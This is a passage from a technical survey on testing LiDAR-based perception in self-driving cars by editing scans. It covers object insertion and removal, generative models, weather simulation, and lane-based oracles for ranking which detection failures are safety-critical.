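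A scan makes several of these checks easier. The laser supplies its own light, so the tester doesn't have to match brightness or add a shadow from the sun. The tester only has to create the shadow that the new car would cast in the laser's light, as in MultiTest. Every point has a measured distance, so the tester can calculate whether the new car would occupy the same space as a pedestrian.

Pasting a recorded car at its original distance and angle leaves little choice of position. Rotating the car around the vertical axis through the sensor allows more positions while keeping the distance the same and the same side facing the scanner, but it also turns the car's heading. Moving a car 20 m ahead sideways by one lane, about 3.5 m, takes a rotation of 10 degrees, which leaves the car 10 degrees askew in its new lane. A rotation of 90 degrees puts a car that was driving ahead beside the sensor,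 facing away from it and at right angles to its original heading. The tester therefore has to check the new position against the road's direction as well as its surface.

### The gap behind a removed car

Removing a vehicle is harder, because the tester has to supply data instead of deleting it. Woodlief and colleagues tried it on photographs with inpainting, in which a neural network fills a hole in an image. The car disappeared, but distortions and odd lighting in the filled region hinted at where it had been. The correct labels for that region were also uncertain. The team left removal out of the 2022 tests.

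The hole left by removing a car is better defined in a scan. By the earlier estimate, the rear of a car 15 m away returns up to about 890 points. Without the car, those pulses would have continued in the same directions until they hit something else. The tester knows each direction exactly and has to invent only the distance and the strength of the reflection.

For a pulse that would have reached a flat road, the distance follows from the sensor's height h and the pulse's downward angle θ:

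r = h / sin θ.

KITTI's scanner was 1.73 m above the ground, so a pulse angled 4 degrees down meets a flat road after 24.8 m. If the road rises by one degree from where the car stood, the pulse meets it about 2 m sooner. A tester can estimate this slope from the visible road on either side, but must assume that the surface continues smoothly across the gap, with no hidden kerb, ditch or speed bump.

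The pulses that hit the upper part of the car are a bigger problem. If the far edge of a roof 1.5 m high is 17 m from the scanner, the car hides the road behind it out to about 128 m, beyond the scanner's range. Without the car, a pulse that only just hit its top would probably have hit a house front or a parked van long before it reached the road, and the formula for a flat road can't give the distance to those objects.

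The tester doesn't have to guess what was really there, however. Suppose the removed car had hidden a cyclist riding in front of it. An edited scan that shows empty road there is still a fair test, because conformity only requires a street that could exist. The risk is that the edit introduces details that a scan of a real street wouldn't contain, such as a perfectly smooth surface without measurement errors, or a visible seam where the invented points meet the recorded ones.

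A tester can get a more natural surface by copying a neighbouring slice of the same scan and rotating it around the sensor, so that each beam keeps its downward angle. The copied points have real roughness and reflections, but the tester has to assume that the street beside the removed car resembles the street behind it. If the car was parked, other scans from the same drive are a better source. Behley and colleagues combined successive KITTI scans by using the recording car's estimated position in each one. As the recording car drives past a parked car, it records much of the surface that was hidden a few seconds earlier. The tester could fill the gap with those measurements, after thinning them to the density expected from the original viewpoint.

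The labels also need care. If the system labels some of the invented points "car", it may have made a mistake, or it may have responded correctly to a seam that looks like a bumper. A tester could score only the recorded points around the invented ones. This is safer, but it would miss cases where the system still reports a car that has been removed.

As a control for removal, a tester can also take a scan of open road, delete the points that an imaginary car would have hidden, fill the gap by the usual method, and compare the system's labels with those on the untouched scan, which has the real points for that gap. Any difference in the labels is therefore due to the filling.

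### Dents, sizes and reflections

The other operators leave most of the scan alone. The expected labels follow from the edit, and each edit has its own way of going wrong:

| Edit | Expected labels | What a real sensor would require |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vehicle | "Car" on the new points, old labels elsewhere | No points left in its shadow |
| Remove a vehicle | Those of the surface that fills the gap | Plausible points where the car and its shadow were |
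| Deform a vehicle | Unchanged | Points that stay on their beams |
| Rescale a vehicle | "Car" on all its points | More or fewer points and a new shadow |
| Change its reflected intensity | Unchanged | Values that fit paint, glass and number plates |
| Replace a sign | "Traffic sign" on the new points | The right density for the sign's distance |

Deforming intact cars is attractive because training data contains few wrecks. Woodlief and colleagues wanted to test with crashed and overturned vehicles, but their image dataset, Cityscapes, doesn't label crashed cars, so they had none to copy. *3D-VField* (2021) deforms cars in a way that fits how the sensor works: it moves a car's points only along the line of sight and neither adds nor removes any. This avoids the arbitrary directions of SORBET's shifts and works for moderate damage. But many pulses would pass over a car crushed to half its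 height, and the edit would have to remove the points they had produced. *3D-VField* searches for deformations that mislead a detector and uses them for training, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary dents cause errors, but it warns that damaged and rare cars can fool popular box detectors.

Rescaling breaks the beam pattern sooner. Widening a 1.8 m car by 10% moves each side out by 9 cm. At 20 m, the scanner's pulses are 3.1 cm apart, so about three more columns of pulses should hit the car on each side. An operator that only stretches the existing points leaves these columns out.

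The change in reflected intensity is like the simplest edit of 2022, which repainted cars by shifting their hue. That edit left dark windows alone, as intended, but it also turned red brake lights blue. An operator that changes the intensity of a whole car uniformly would cause a similar problem in a scan, because it would also alter number plates and reflectors, which return far more light than paint. To simulate much darker paint, the operator would also have to delete some points, as SORBET's colour edit did.

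### When a wrong label counts

Segmentation systems nearly always mislabel a few points at the edges of objects, so a test can't require perfect agreement. Woodlief and colleagues scored each system by the share of pixels it labelled correctly, then compared its scores on the original and edited images. They ignored drops of less than one percentage point as noise, and called drops of one to five percentage points moderate, five to ten significant, and more than ten extreme. For scale, the bonnet of the recording car fills about 4.3% of each image.

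Subtracting the original score leaves out mistakes the system made before the edit, whereas MultiTest's error counts include them. But the threshold measures area, and missing a small obstacle can be dangerous. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so one percentage point is roughly 20,000 pixels. The smallest pedestrian the software allows is 50 pixels tall and covers at most 2,500 pixels. A system could fail to label that pedestrian at all, and the test would treat the change as noise. A missed pedestrian would have to be about 250 pixels tall and 80 wide to count.

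The same rule would be just as coarse for a scan. One per cent of 120,000 points is 1,200, and the rear of a car more than about 13 m away returns fewer than that. A useful rule for LiDAR has to be based on the edited object or on particular kinds of confusion, such as vehicle points labelled "road". Christian and colleagues say they built their oracles to identify potentially safety-critical errors, which is a different aim from measuring a general loss of accuracy. Later work at the Technical University of Munich explicitly ranks failures by how dangerous they are.

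### How far to trust the failures

Woodlief and colleagues ran 150,000 edited images through each system, 50,000 for each of three operators: adding a car, adding a person and repainting a car. They first discarded the 42 of 3,475 original images on which even the best system scored below 95%, so that failures would come from the edit and not from a scene that was already too hard. Each remaining image was used for about 44 tests on average, so the tests cover far fewer than 150,000 independent street scenes.

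Software that edits existing labels still avoids nearly all the work of labelling images by hand. In earlier studies, people took more than 90 minutes to label one driving image. At that rate, 150,000 images would take more than 225,000 hours, or over a century of full-time work for one person.

Christian and colleagues report a low rate of false positives in their 50,000 LiDAR tests. This is less reassuring if the rate is a share of all tests than if it is a share of the failures. Suppose that 2% of 50,000 scans are unrealistic, and that a system fails on half of those but on only 1% of the realistic ones. It then fails on 500 unrealistic scans and 490 realistic ones, so more than half of the failures are false. A developer deciding what to repair needs to know the share among the failures, which a tester can estimate by inspecting only the failing scans. Woodlief and colleagues chose their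 one-point threshold partly to keep such inspection by hand feasible.

As with MultiTest's scans, people inspecting the photographs by eye can miss subtle traces of an edit, and a 2022 experiment suggests that the photographs contained such traces. Woodlief and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 48,000 original and edited images, hoping that it would learn to reject the unrealistic ones. It learned to tell edited images from originals, but not realistic edits from unrealistic ones. The network may have relied on missing shadows, which people can see too, or on faint edges around the copied cars. Because the network could recognise the edits, a perception system might also respond to them. Edited scans may have the same problem, although copied LiDAR points come from a real sensor.

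Benchmark scores could hardly have predicted how the image systems would do, because the scores were so close. Woodlief and colleagues had picked the five best Cityscapes entries with public code and trained models, and these scored between 83.3 and 85.4. For LiDAR, *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that 3D perception models remained vulnerable to corrupted scans even as their scores on standard benchmarks improved, but its corruptions don't show how a system handles a dented van.

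Anyone can extend the Virginia tests to newer systems. According to ICSE's *Artifact* (2023), the tool is public, along with versions of all five systems that Christian and colleagues tested.

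## Inserting real recordings and generated objects: Point Cloud Recombination and diffusion models

The main objection to testing with edited scans is that a detector may fail because of traces left by the editing, like those in the Virginia photographs, rather than because of the scene. The traces can also make an obstacle easier to find than a real one, so the detector passes a test it would fail on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls these two errors "false alarms" and "false confidence".

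Two newer ways of making inserted objects are meant to leave fewer traces. One uses recordings of real objects, made in a hall with the same type of sensor as the street scans. The other uses neural networks trained on real scans to generate an object's points.

### Evidence that the edit is not to blame

The most direct way to check an edit is with a matched pair of scans. A tester scans a street with an obstacle in it, scans it again without the obstacle, edits the obstacle into the second scan, and compares the result with the first. Any difference larger than that between two scans of an unchanged street comes from the edit. Ideally the tester also runs the detector on both the first scan and the edited one. Someone has to stage every pair, and the result covers only the objects, distances and weather in those pairs. Even so, 132 of the 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving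 Systems Testing* compared simulation and reality directly or in matched conditions, while only 21 relied on human or other qualitative judgement.

An easier check is to edit the scan without changing the meaning of the scene, for example by replacing every car with another car in the same position. *LiDAR-EDIT* (Ho, Thach and Zhu, 2024) did this with the 6,019 validation scans of nuScenes. Its software removes the annotated objects, fills the gaps with a neural network, and inserts cars from a library. These cars come from real scans, and another network has added the sides the scanner could not see.

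Ho and colleagues then ran VoxelNeXt, a voxel-based detector trained on real scans. Its average precision for cars was 0.672 on the real scans and 0.785 on the edited ones, so the inserted cars were easier to detect than real cars. They may have been too clean, since the software does not simulate pulses that fail to return. For the other classes, the score fell from 0.326 to 0.290, mostly because the detector reported objects that were not there in the filled background. The mean over all classes fell only from 0.361 to 0.340 because the rise for cars partly offset the fall for the other classes.

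A neutral edit of this kind can also serve as a baseline. Suppose a detector loses 3% of cars when a tester replaces them in place, and 10% when the tester moves them into the next lane. Artefacts then probably account for about three of the ten percentage points. This assumes the artefacts have the same effect in both positions, which may be wrong if the moved car is further away or stands against a different background.

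Ho and colleagues also ran a version of the control for removal described in the previous section. They deleted the points in a car-sized region 10 m from the sensor, in a direction with no objects, then filled the gap and compared the filled-in points with the real ones. On two measures based on neural-network features, their network's points were about 10% closer to the real ones than points copied from a neighbouring slice of the scan. That is a modest gain over a very crude method, and they did not check whether either filling changed a detector's output.

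Statistical similarity is easier to compute but is weaker evidence. The Fréchet range distance, for example, summarises whole scans, and a car with 500 points makes up only 0.4% of a KITTI scan. Similar statistics also don't guarantee similar detections. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023) compared real scans with simulated scans of the same scenarios and found very similar distributions of points and objects, but object detectors still showed a gap between the two sets. Human judgement has the same weakness, because inputs that look alike to people can produce different responses in a neural network.

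### Recording targets in a sports hall

Researchers first combined separate recordings to make training data. *Real3D-Aug* (2022) pastes real objects into other scans and accounts for the points they hide. In *Paved2Paradise* (2023), Alcorn and Schwartz recorded objects and backgrounds separately and combined them. A detector trained on their objects and KITTI backgrounds did about as well as one trained on KITTI itself.

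In *Point Cloud Recombination*, Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to testing. Like Woodlief and colleagues, they accept only test data that a real sensor could have produced. They give the example of a paramedic's jacket whose reflective strips returned so much light that the sensor lost the points on the duller cloth beside them. When they tried several commercial simulators on reflective objects, all of them made the strips brighter but left the neighbouring points in place. A real recording includes this effect even if nobody thought to model it.

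The team used an Ouster OS1-128 sensor. For the street scans, they mounted it 1.80 m above the ground on a research vehicle and drove through modern and historic city streets, suburbs, villages and countryside. They recorded the targets in a laboratory hall at distances of up to 10 m and in a sports hall at up to 35 m. A mobile robot moved clothed mannequins to precise positions. Software then cut out the points inside a predefined box and stored the target's position, so nobody had to annotate the scan by hand.

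The targets included a pedestrian standing, running and falling, a postal worker carrying a parcel, crouching and lying down, a person pushing a bicycle, and a firefighter with reflective material on about 40% of the upper body. The mannequins had to be fully clothed because the team could not reproduce how human skin reflects the laser.

A tester can only move a recorded target by rotating it around the sensor, as with cars pasted from a dataset. But here the robot can record the target again at whatever distance and angle a test requires.

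### Merging a target into a street scan

A drone films each type of target from all sides, and software turns the footage into a closed 3D model. The model is needed only to work out what the target hides. The merging then takes about 1.8 seconds per target:

1. The software turns copies of the model to different angles, fits each one to the target's recorded points, and keeps the best fit.
2. It draws a line from every point in the street scan to the sensor and deletes the point if the line passes through the model.
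3. It adds the target's recorded points, with their original intensities.

Using the model in the second step matters for targets like the firefighter, whose reflective clothing leaves holes in the recorded points. A real body still blocks the laser there, so if the software relied on the recorded points alone, it would leave parts of the background visible through the firefighter's chest.

The published algorithm handles objects in front of the target poorly. It adds all the target's points, including any that a lamp post nearer the sensor should hide, much as MultiTest does with its cars. Contrary to the description in the text, the pseudocode also deletes every street point whose line of sight meets the model, even if the point is nearer the sensor than the model. This would remove the lamp post as well. The placement rules prevent collisions but don't clearly rule out putting a target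 behind another object.

### How close the merged scans come to real ones

Padusinski and colleagues tested the method by scanning five backgrounds with and without a target in front of them. They then merged the target into each empty scan and compared the result with the real scan containing the target, looking only at the target and the region behind it. As a baseline, they compared two real scans taken seconds apart.

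| Background | Typical deviation (cm) | Largest deviation (cm) | Matching points (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1.7 | 15.9 | 99.70 |
| Car | 2.6 | 25.0 | 99.19 |
| Bicycles | 3.9 | 86.5 | 99.29 |
| Tree | 2.4 | 8.6 | 99.11 |
| Bushes | 2.7 | 60.5 | 98.81 |
| Two real scans | 1.3 | 12.3 | 99.96 |

The typical deviation is the root mean square distance from a point in one scan to the nearest point in the other. The last column combines the shares of points in each scan that have a close counterpart in the other, but the article does not define "close". For the tree, the article also gives a Chamfer distance (the sum of two average squared distances) that is too large to be consistent with a maximum deviation of 8.6 cm, so at least one of the tree's figures must be wrong.

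Padusinski and colleagues regard deviations within the range of the two real scans as indistinguishable from reality. None of the backgrounds meets that standard on typical deviation or matching points, although the wall comes close. The researchers still judge the differences small enough for use in validation. The largest reliable deviations occur at the bicycles and bushes, which have irregular surfaces with many gaps. Some of the difference at the bushes may come from leaves that moved between scans.

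A more serious limitation is that the inserted points came from the same scan used for comparison. The target was therefore identical in both versions, and the experiment tested only how well the software deletes hidden points. It did not show whether a mannequin recorded in a sports hall produces the same sensor data as one standing in a street. Testing that would require merging a hall recording into a street scan and comparing the result with a scan of the same mannequin at that spot. The method also does not yet cover strong sunlight, rain or large temperature differences, and it handles transparent surfaces and light that bounces between the target and its surroundings poorly.

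The article contains no detector results, although pedestrian detection is the intended use. The method's main promise for such tests is that testers can change one factor at a time, which ordinary driving data rarely allows. If a detector misses a crouching postal worker in front of a hedge, the tester can keep the hedge and change the pose, then keep the pose and change the background.

### Filling a masked part of the scan

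A recording requires a physical object, whereas a generative model can produce a car that was never there. Most recent models of this kind are diffusion models, which researchers developed for pictures, so the scan first has to become a picture. For a point with coordinates x, y and z, measured from the sensor, the software calculates

r = √(x² + y² + z²), θ = atan2(y, x), φ = atan2(z, √(x² + y²)).

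A range image stores each LiDAR point in a pixel. The point's horizontal angle θ determines the pixel's column, and its vertical angle φ determines the row. The pixel stores the distance r and the reflected intensity. Reversing the calculation turns the image back into points. Each pixel holds only one distance, so a car painted into the image automatically replaces the background it hides.

To train a diffusion model, the software adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. To create an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. For editing, the network also receives the surrounding scan and a mask that marks the region to fill.

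Uppur, Kumar and Kumar (2025), in *Range-EDIT*, trained such a model on cars from KITTI-360, a later dataset from the makers of KITTI. They mark the outline of the desired car in the range image and extend it to its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. This smooths out errors in the point labels and includes some of the background around the car. The training error counts only inside the mask:

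loss = average of ‖m · (ε − ε̂)‖²,

where ε is the noise that the software added, ε̂ is the network's prediction, and m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside.

Like real cars, the generated cars have missing points at the windscreen and windows. The overly clean cars of LiDAR-EDIT had no such gaps. The generated cars also have distinct intensities at the rear lights and number plates, and the model learned both details from real scans. Uppur and colleagues also created scenes that are not in KITTI-360, such as a car standing across the road and a sequence in which two cars collide.

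The paper compares the full method only with reduced versions of itself. Using the convex hull lowered the Chamfer distance between generated and real points from 20.1 to 8.4, but lowered the Fréchet range distance by only 1%, from 969 to 960. Two further measures were calculated after scaling the generated points to a standard size, so they assess a car's shape but may not show that it is too small or in the wrong place. A tester needs to know the car's size and position are right before using its box as ground truth.

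Uppur and colleagues did not test a detector. They report that the method has difficulty with distant cars, whose masks are small. By the earlier estimate, the rear of a car 50 m away covers at most about 80 pixels. The outline also doesn't directly specify distance, because a small car nearby and a large one farther away can have the same outline.

### Editing camera and LiDAR data together

*MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a diffusion model that edits a photograph and the matching scan at the same time. The user supplies a 3D box for the new object and a picture of what it should look like. While removing the noise, the network exchanges information between the photograph and the range image so both show the same object. The software then copies the result into the original scan, replacing only points that lay inside the box before the edit or lie inside it afterwards.

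Buburuzan and colleagues tested the model with a neutral edit. They replaced each of 372 cars and pedestrians from the nuScenes validation data with a generated version of itself in the same position, based on a picture taken at a different time. They then ran BEVFusion, a detector that uses both cameras and LiDAR, on the original and edited scenes.

| Measure | Cars: original / edited | Pedestrians: original / edited |
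|---|---|---|
| Average precision, all objects in the scenes | 0.885 / 0.878 | 0.873 / 0.863 |
| Position error, replaced objects (m) | 0.145 / 0.299 | 0.103 / 0.140 |
| Heading error, replaced objects (degrees) | 1.4 / 9.2 | 26 / 43 |

Average precision hardly changed, but Buburuzan and colleagues acknowledge that it is a weak measure here because most scenes also contain objects that the model did not edit. The errors for the replaced objects are more informative. For cars, the position error doubled to 30 cm. If the whole error were sideways, a typical car box would be at the limit of KITTI's 70% overlap rule, and a tester using that rule would count many failures caused by the edit. These errors also cover only the replaced objects that BEVFusion detected.

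The experiment used the detector to evaluate the edit, so it can't show whether BEVFusion misjudged the position of a correctly generated car or correctly located a car that the diffusion model had put slightly off its box. Compression of the range image may have contributed to the discrepancy. Compressing and restoring the image was enough to change the distance of points on objects by a median of 3.7 cm, more than the 2 cm errors that SORBET added.

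The 372 objects were also favourable cases. Each had at least 64 LiDAR points, was at least 70% visible, and measured at least 100 by 100 pixels in the photograph. The model is less reliable outside these conditions. It generated a brown car when given a picture of a horse, and it can fail when asked to put a truck on a pavement. These failures matter because one of the main reasons for editing scans is to test rare objects in unusual places.

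### Newer generators

Newer papers address some of these problems. *L3DR* (2026) adds a network that corrects the generated points in three dimensions. The system in *Learning to Generate 4D LiDAR Sequences* (2025) lets a user insert, delete or drag objects in a list of boxes and regenerates the scan with only local changes. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) describes a model that generates long, consistent sequences as fast as a real sensor records them, which would allow tests of tracking as well as detection.

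Other systems generate or reconstruct the whole street. *LidarDM* (Zyrianov, Che and colleagues) uses diffusion to create a 3D street from a map, adds generated vehicles and pedestrians, and then casts rays at the scene to produce a scan. CenterPoint's average precision for vehicles was 56.4% on these scans and 59.7% on real scans with the same layouts. *URL-Sim* (2026) reconstructs a recorded street in 3D so that users can remove, replace or insert objects, but large changes of viewpoint may distort areas that the sensor never recorded. With both systems, artefacts can occur anywhere in the scan, whereas the edits described above leave most of the recorded street unchanged.

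### Recorded, ray-cast and generated objects compared

| | Recorded | Ray-cast | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Real sensor response, if conditions match | Correct geometry; reflections and lost pulses only as modelled | Learns reflections and lost pulses, but may distort shape and position |
| Cost | Hall, robot and a session for each target | Low once 3D models are available | Large training set, then little work per object |
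| Variety | Only recorded targets, distances and angles | Any model in any position | Any position, but mainly the classes seen in training |
| Annotation | Measured during recording | Follows exactly from the 3D model | Reliable only if the object fills the requested box |

The difference in annotation affects the test verdict most. The tester knows where a recorded or ray-cast object is and derives the bounding box from it, whereas a generative model takes the box as input and may produce an object that doesn't fit it exactly. A looser IoU threshold would tolerate such errors, but it would also hide real detector errors.

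The categories can overlap. *LiDARsim* (2020) casts rays at 3D objects built from real scans. It attributes the poor realism of earlier simulators partly to artist-made scenes with too little variety, and partly to physics that ignored surface material and the angle at which the laser hits. The cars in LiDAR-EDIT are half recorded and half completed by a network, and they turned out too easy to detect. Edits that start from real data therefore still need to be neutral.

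None of these experiments ran one detector on recorded, ray-cast and generated versions of the same object in the same place, so the ranking by fidelity is based more on how the methods work than on measured results. A tester could search widely for failures with ray-cast or generated objects, which are easy to vary, and then recreate the most important failures with a recorded target.

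## Deciding which failures are dangerous: the Technical University of Munich tests

When a computer both makes the edits and judges the outputs, failed tests accumulate faster than people can examine them. *MetaLiDAR* (2024) presents a tool for inserting, deleting and transforming individual objects in a scan, and reports 181,547 inconsistent behaviours from five detectors. One person spending two minutes on each would need about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work.

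An IoU threshold doesn't help decide which failures to examine first. If a box shifts half a metre sideways, the overlap falls by the same amount whether the car is stopped directly ahead or parked off the road 45 m away. MultiTest's search gave near objects more weight, but distance alone is also a poor guide, because a car in a parking bay 10 m away may matter less than one stopped in the lane at 40 m.

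In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich judged tests by whether an edit shifted a detected box into or out of the lane that the self-driving car, or "ego vehicle", would probably follow. Of half a million tests, about 48,000 failed under IoU measures and 342 under the oracle "shift out of ego lane".

### Turning, stretching and fogging a scan

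Guo, Feng and Chen (2022) describe LiRTest as the first automated testing tool for LiDAR-based self-driving cars. It applies affine and weather transformations to recorded scans and judges several detectors by a metamorphic relation designed for driving.

An affine transformation replaces each point p with Ap + t, where A is a 3 × 3 matrix and t is a fixed shift. The matrix can rotate, scale or shear the points. If the tester rotates the whole scan, the boxes should rotate with it, just as a car's box should move when the tester moves the car.

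Some of these edits produce more plausible LiDAR scans than others. Scaling the whole scan around the sensor by 5% leaves every point on its original beam. A 3.9 m car becomes 4.1 m long and the sensor's height rises from 1.73 m to 1.82 m, so the result could be a real street seen from a slightly taller vehicle. But scaling by 25% makes pedestrians 2.2 m tall. Shearing moves points sideways in proportion to their height, which makes walls and lamp posts lean and takes the points off their beams.

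The weather edits rest on how light travels through fog, rain and snow. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share of its light that survives the trip to an object at distance r and back is

exp(−2αr),

where α measures how strongly the fog absorbs and scatters light. When people can see about 100 m, α is about 0.03 per metre. A reflection from 20 m away then keeps 30% of its clear-weather strength, and one from 50 m away keeps 5%. The operator deletes a point if its reflection becomes too weak for the sensor to register.

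Droplets and snowflakes also reflect light back to the sensor, which adds points where there is no solid object. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) models both effects. In its simulated rain and snow, distant points disappear and scattered points appear near the sensor, with more scattering in snow. The simulated fog removes every point beyond a certain distance and makes the measured distances less certain, which blurs the shapes of the remaining objects.

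Simulation is useful here because recordings of bad weather are scarce. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds* (2021) lists eight recent driving datasets, none of which made it possible to compare detectors across different kinds of bad weather. Testers can now use ready-made operators for editing scans. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses 31 LiDAR perturbations, mostly from two existing collections. They include several versions of snow and rain, as well as shear, scaling and rotation.

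Guo, Feng and Chen report that LiRTest exposed errors under various driving conditions, and that retraining the detectors on its scans made detection more precise. The edited scans also activated different neurons in the detectors, they report. Testers use neuron activation as a rough counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program that a set of tests has run. Activating different neurons indicates that the tests are varied, but not whether the errors they find would matter on the road.

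Weather also makes it harder to decide whether the detector has failed. Fog doesn't move a car, so a test could use the relation that every box should stay where it was, but the detector can't be expected to find a car if the fog has removed all the points on it. *DeepTest* (2017), which tested steering networks on altered camera images, similarly notes that a strict relation raises many false alarms and a permissive one misses real errors. It tolerated deviations about as large as the errors the network already made on the original images. This reduces the number of reported failures, but it selects them by the size of the deviation rather than by how dangerous they are.

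### Edits derived from known defects

Speth and colleagues first interviewed industry experts about defects and derived seven transformations from their answers. They wanted each test to fit into the safety argument that industry standards require, in which a manufacturer explains why a system is safe enough and supports each step with evidence. For example, if an engineer reports that dirt on the sensor's window blocks part of the view, the tester writes a transformation that deletes the points in a narrow sector. Any failure is then evidence about a specific defect. Zhou and Sun's method of scattering random points outside the road has no such link to a known cause.

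In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) give a more general reason for starting from defects. No practical test set can cover every situation a self-driving car may meet, so testers have to limit their data while still including the critical cases.

The data sheets behind SORBET give the errors of a sensor that works as intended. The interviews complement them because engineers also know what goes wrong in use, though they can only name defects they have noticed. An edit that can be traced to its source is also not necessarily realistic.

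In *GeMTest*, Speth and Pretschner present a general framework for metamorphic tests, and its 16 example domains include LiDAR detectors. The framework keeps the edit, the software under test and the oracle in separate functions, so a tester can replace an IoU rule with a lane rule without changing the rest.

### When a box crosses the lane boundary

A minimal version of the two lane oracles needs only a view from above. Let E be the area of the expected lane, b a box that the detector returns on the seed scan, and b′ the box for the same obstacle on the mutated scan. Then:

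- "shift out of ego lane" reports a failure if b overlaps E and b′ does not;
- "shift into ego lane" reports a failure if b does not overlap E and b′ does.

A shift out of the lane is the more dangerous error, because the car may not brake for an obstacle in its way. A shift into the lane can make the car brake unnecessarily, which is mainly a risk to the traffic behind.

In the following example, x is the distance ahead of the car and y is the distance to its left, both in metres. The lane is straight and 3.5 m wide, from y = −1.75 to y = 1.75. Every obstacle is a car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide, pointing along the road. The IoU rule requires an overlap of 0.7.

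| Obstacle | Centre before (x, y) | Centre after (x, y) | IoU | IoU rule | Lane oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parked off the road | (45, −6.0) | (45, −6.5) | 0.57 | Failure | Pass |
| Car standing partly in the lane | (20, 2.4) | (20, 2.7) | 0.71 | Pass | Shift out |
| Car driving ahead | (25, 0.2) | (28, 0.2) | 0.14 | Failure | Pass |
| Car close to the lane | (15, 3.0) | (15, 2.6) | 0.64 | Failure | Shift in |

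Before the edit, the car standing partly in the lane occupies y = 1.5 to y = 3.3, so 25 cm of it is in the way. After the edit, its box begins at y = 1.8 and the lane looks clear. The IoU rule accepts this error, but the lane oracle reports it. A lane oracle can therefore find errors that the IoU rule misses, as well as filter the IoU failures.

The example also depends on what counts as being in the lane. If the rule used the centre of each box instead of its edges, none of the four cars would cross the boundary. Testers also have to decide how to treat a vanished car, since the definition above compares two boxes and one of them is missing. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) lists choices that testers should document, including the safety-relevant area, the criterion for matching boxes, and the treatment of hidden objects and of timing, because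 test results are comparable only if these are known.

A lane boundary is a sharp threshold, like an IoU limit. A box that moves from 1 cm inside the lane to 1 cm outside it fails the test, although 2 cm is within the error of a working sensor. Requiring a minimum shift would remove these cases. As with any metamorphic relation, the box on the seed scan may be the wrong one, so a reported shift out of the lane can be a correction.

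### From 48,000 failures to 342

The 48,000 failures under IoU measures are about 9.6% of the half a million tests, while the 342 under "shift out of ego lane" are about 0.07%. If each failure took two minutes to inspect, one person would need 1,600 hours for the larger set and about 11 hours for the smaller. Speth and colleagues present this reduction as the main practical benefit, since a tester can look at every failure that remains.

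The detectors averaged 68 such failures each, which is enough to study individual cases but a small sample for ranking detectors, especially when split further across seven transformations and two datasets. The 0.07% figure also depends on how severe the edits were and how many of the seed scans had an obstacle in or near the lane.

Geometry alone would make the count small. Under the overlap rule, a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of the lane leaves it only if its box moves sideways by more than 2.65 m, and the largest displacement SORBET found for PointPillars was only 2.3 m. An obstacle that barely reaches into the lane can leave it after a shift of a few centimetres. Failures under this rule should therefore come mostly from obstacles at the edge of the lane, such as badly parked cars, cyclists and vehicles changing lanes. These obstacles matter to a driver, but the car directly ahead usually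 matters more, and the oracle rarely reports an error in that car's position.

### Finding the expected lane

The oracle needs to know where the car is going, which a scan doesn't directly show. The simplest assumption is a straight strip in front of the car, but it fails on bends. On a curve with a radius R, the middle of the lane at a distance x ahead lies about

x² / (2R)

to the side of the straight line. For a radius of 200 m, this is 1 m at a distance of 20 m and 4 m at a distance of 40 m. At 40 m, the straight strip therefore covers the neighbouring lane or the verge. The oracle would ignore a car ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane and watch one that is not in its way.

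A tester can do better by bending the strip to match the car's current speed and rate of turn. This works in the middle of a curve but fails just before one, when the car is still driving straight. A detailed map solves that problem if the dataset includes one and the car's position on it is accurate to a few decimetres. Even a perfect map doesn't show that the car is about to change lanes, so the tester would need the car's planned path to account for that.

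A wrong lane doesn't create a failure by itself, because the oracle applies the same lane to both outputs, and a box that doesn't move can't cross the boundary. But a wrong lane changes which obstacles are near the boundary, so the number of failures can look normal even when the test is checking the wrong part of the street.

### Dangerous errors that stay on one side of the line

The car driving ahead in the example shows the largest weakness of the two oracles. The edit moves its box 3 m further away, but the box stays in the lane and both oracles pass it. A self-driving car that overestimates the gap by 3 m may follow too closely or brake too late. A lane rule measures errors across the road, so it can miss the errors along the road that many collisions depend on.

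It also misses people who are about to enter the lane. Suppose a pedestrian 0.6 m wide stands at the kerb 25 m ahead, with her centre at y = −2.6, and starts to cross at 1.4 m/s. She reaches the lane after 0.4 seconds. A car driving at 50 km/h would take 1.8 seconds to reach her and can brake to a stop in about 12 m, so it has time to stop if the software reacts promptly. If an edit shifts her box to y = −3.4, the old and new boxes don't overlap, and the IoU rule reports a failure. The lane oracles report nothing, because both boxes are outside the lane.

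A car on a crossing road can be much further from the lane and just as dangerous. If its front is 16 m to the side of the lane and it drives at 10 m/s, it enters the lane after 1.6 seconds and leaves it after about 2.4. A self-driving car 30 m from the crossing, again at 50 km/h, arrives after 2.2 seconds, while the other car is still in the lane. An error of several metres in the other car's position would pass both lane oracles.

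An obstacle's position in one scan doesn't show where it is going. In the Uber crash, the software misclassified Elaine Herzberg for about four seconds before it placed her in the car's path, and an oracle that checked only the lane would have ignored that whole period. A tester could extend the checked area to cover everything that could reach the lane within, say, three seconds. That would catch the pedestrian and the crossing car, but it requires knowing each obstacle's speed and direction, and it would bring back many of the failures the lane rule removed. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes this as a major limitation of metamorphic testing in general, because safety-relevant relations are hard to formulate when other road users behave unpredictably.

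### Whether the remaining failures are the right ones

Reducing 48,000 failures to 342 isn't in itself evidence that the lane oracle chooses well, because picking 342 at random would save as much time. The case for the oracle rests on the plausible argument that a car is in danger when its software wrongly places an obstacle outside its path. That argument is a much better reason to treat the reported failures as dangerous than to dismiss the rest.

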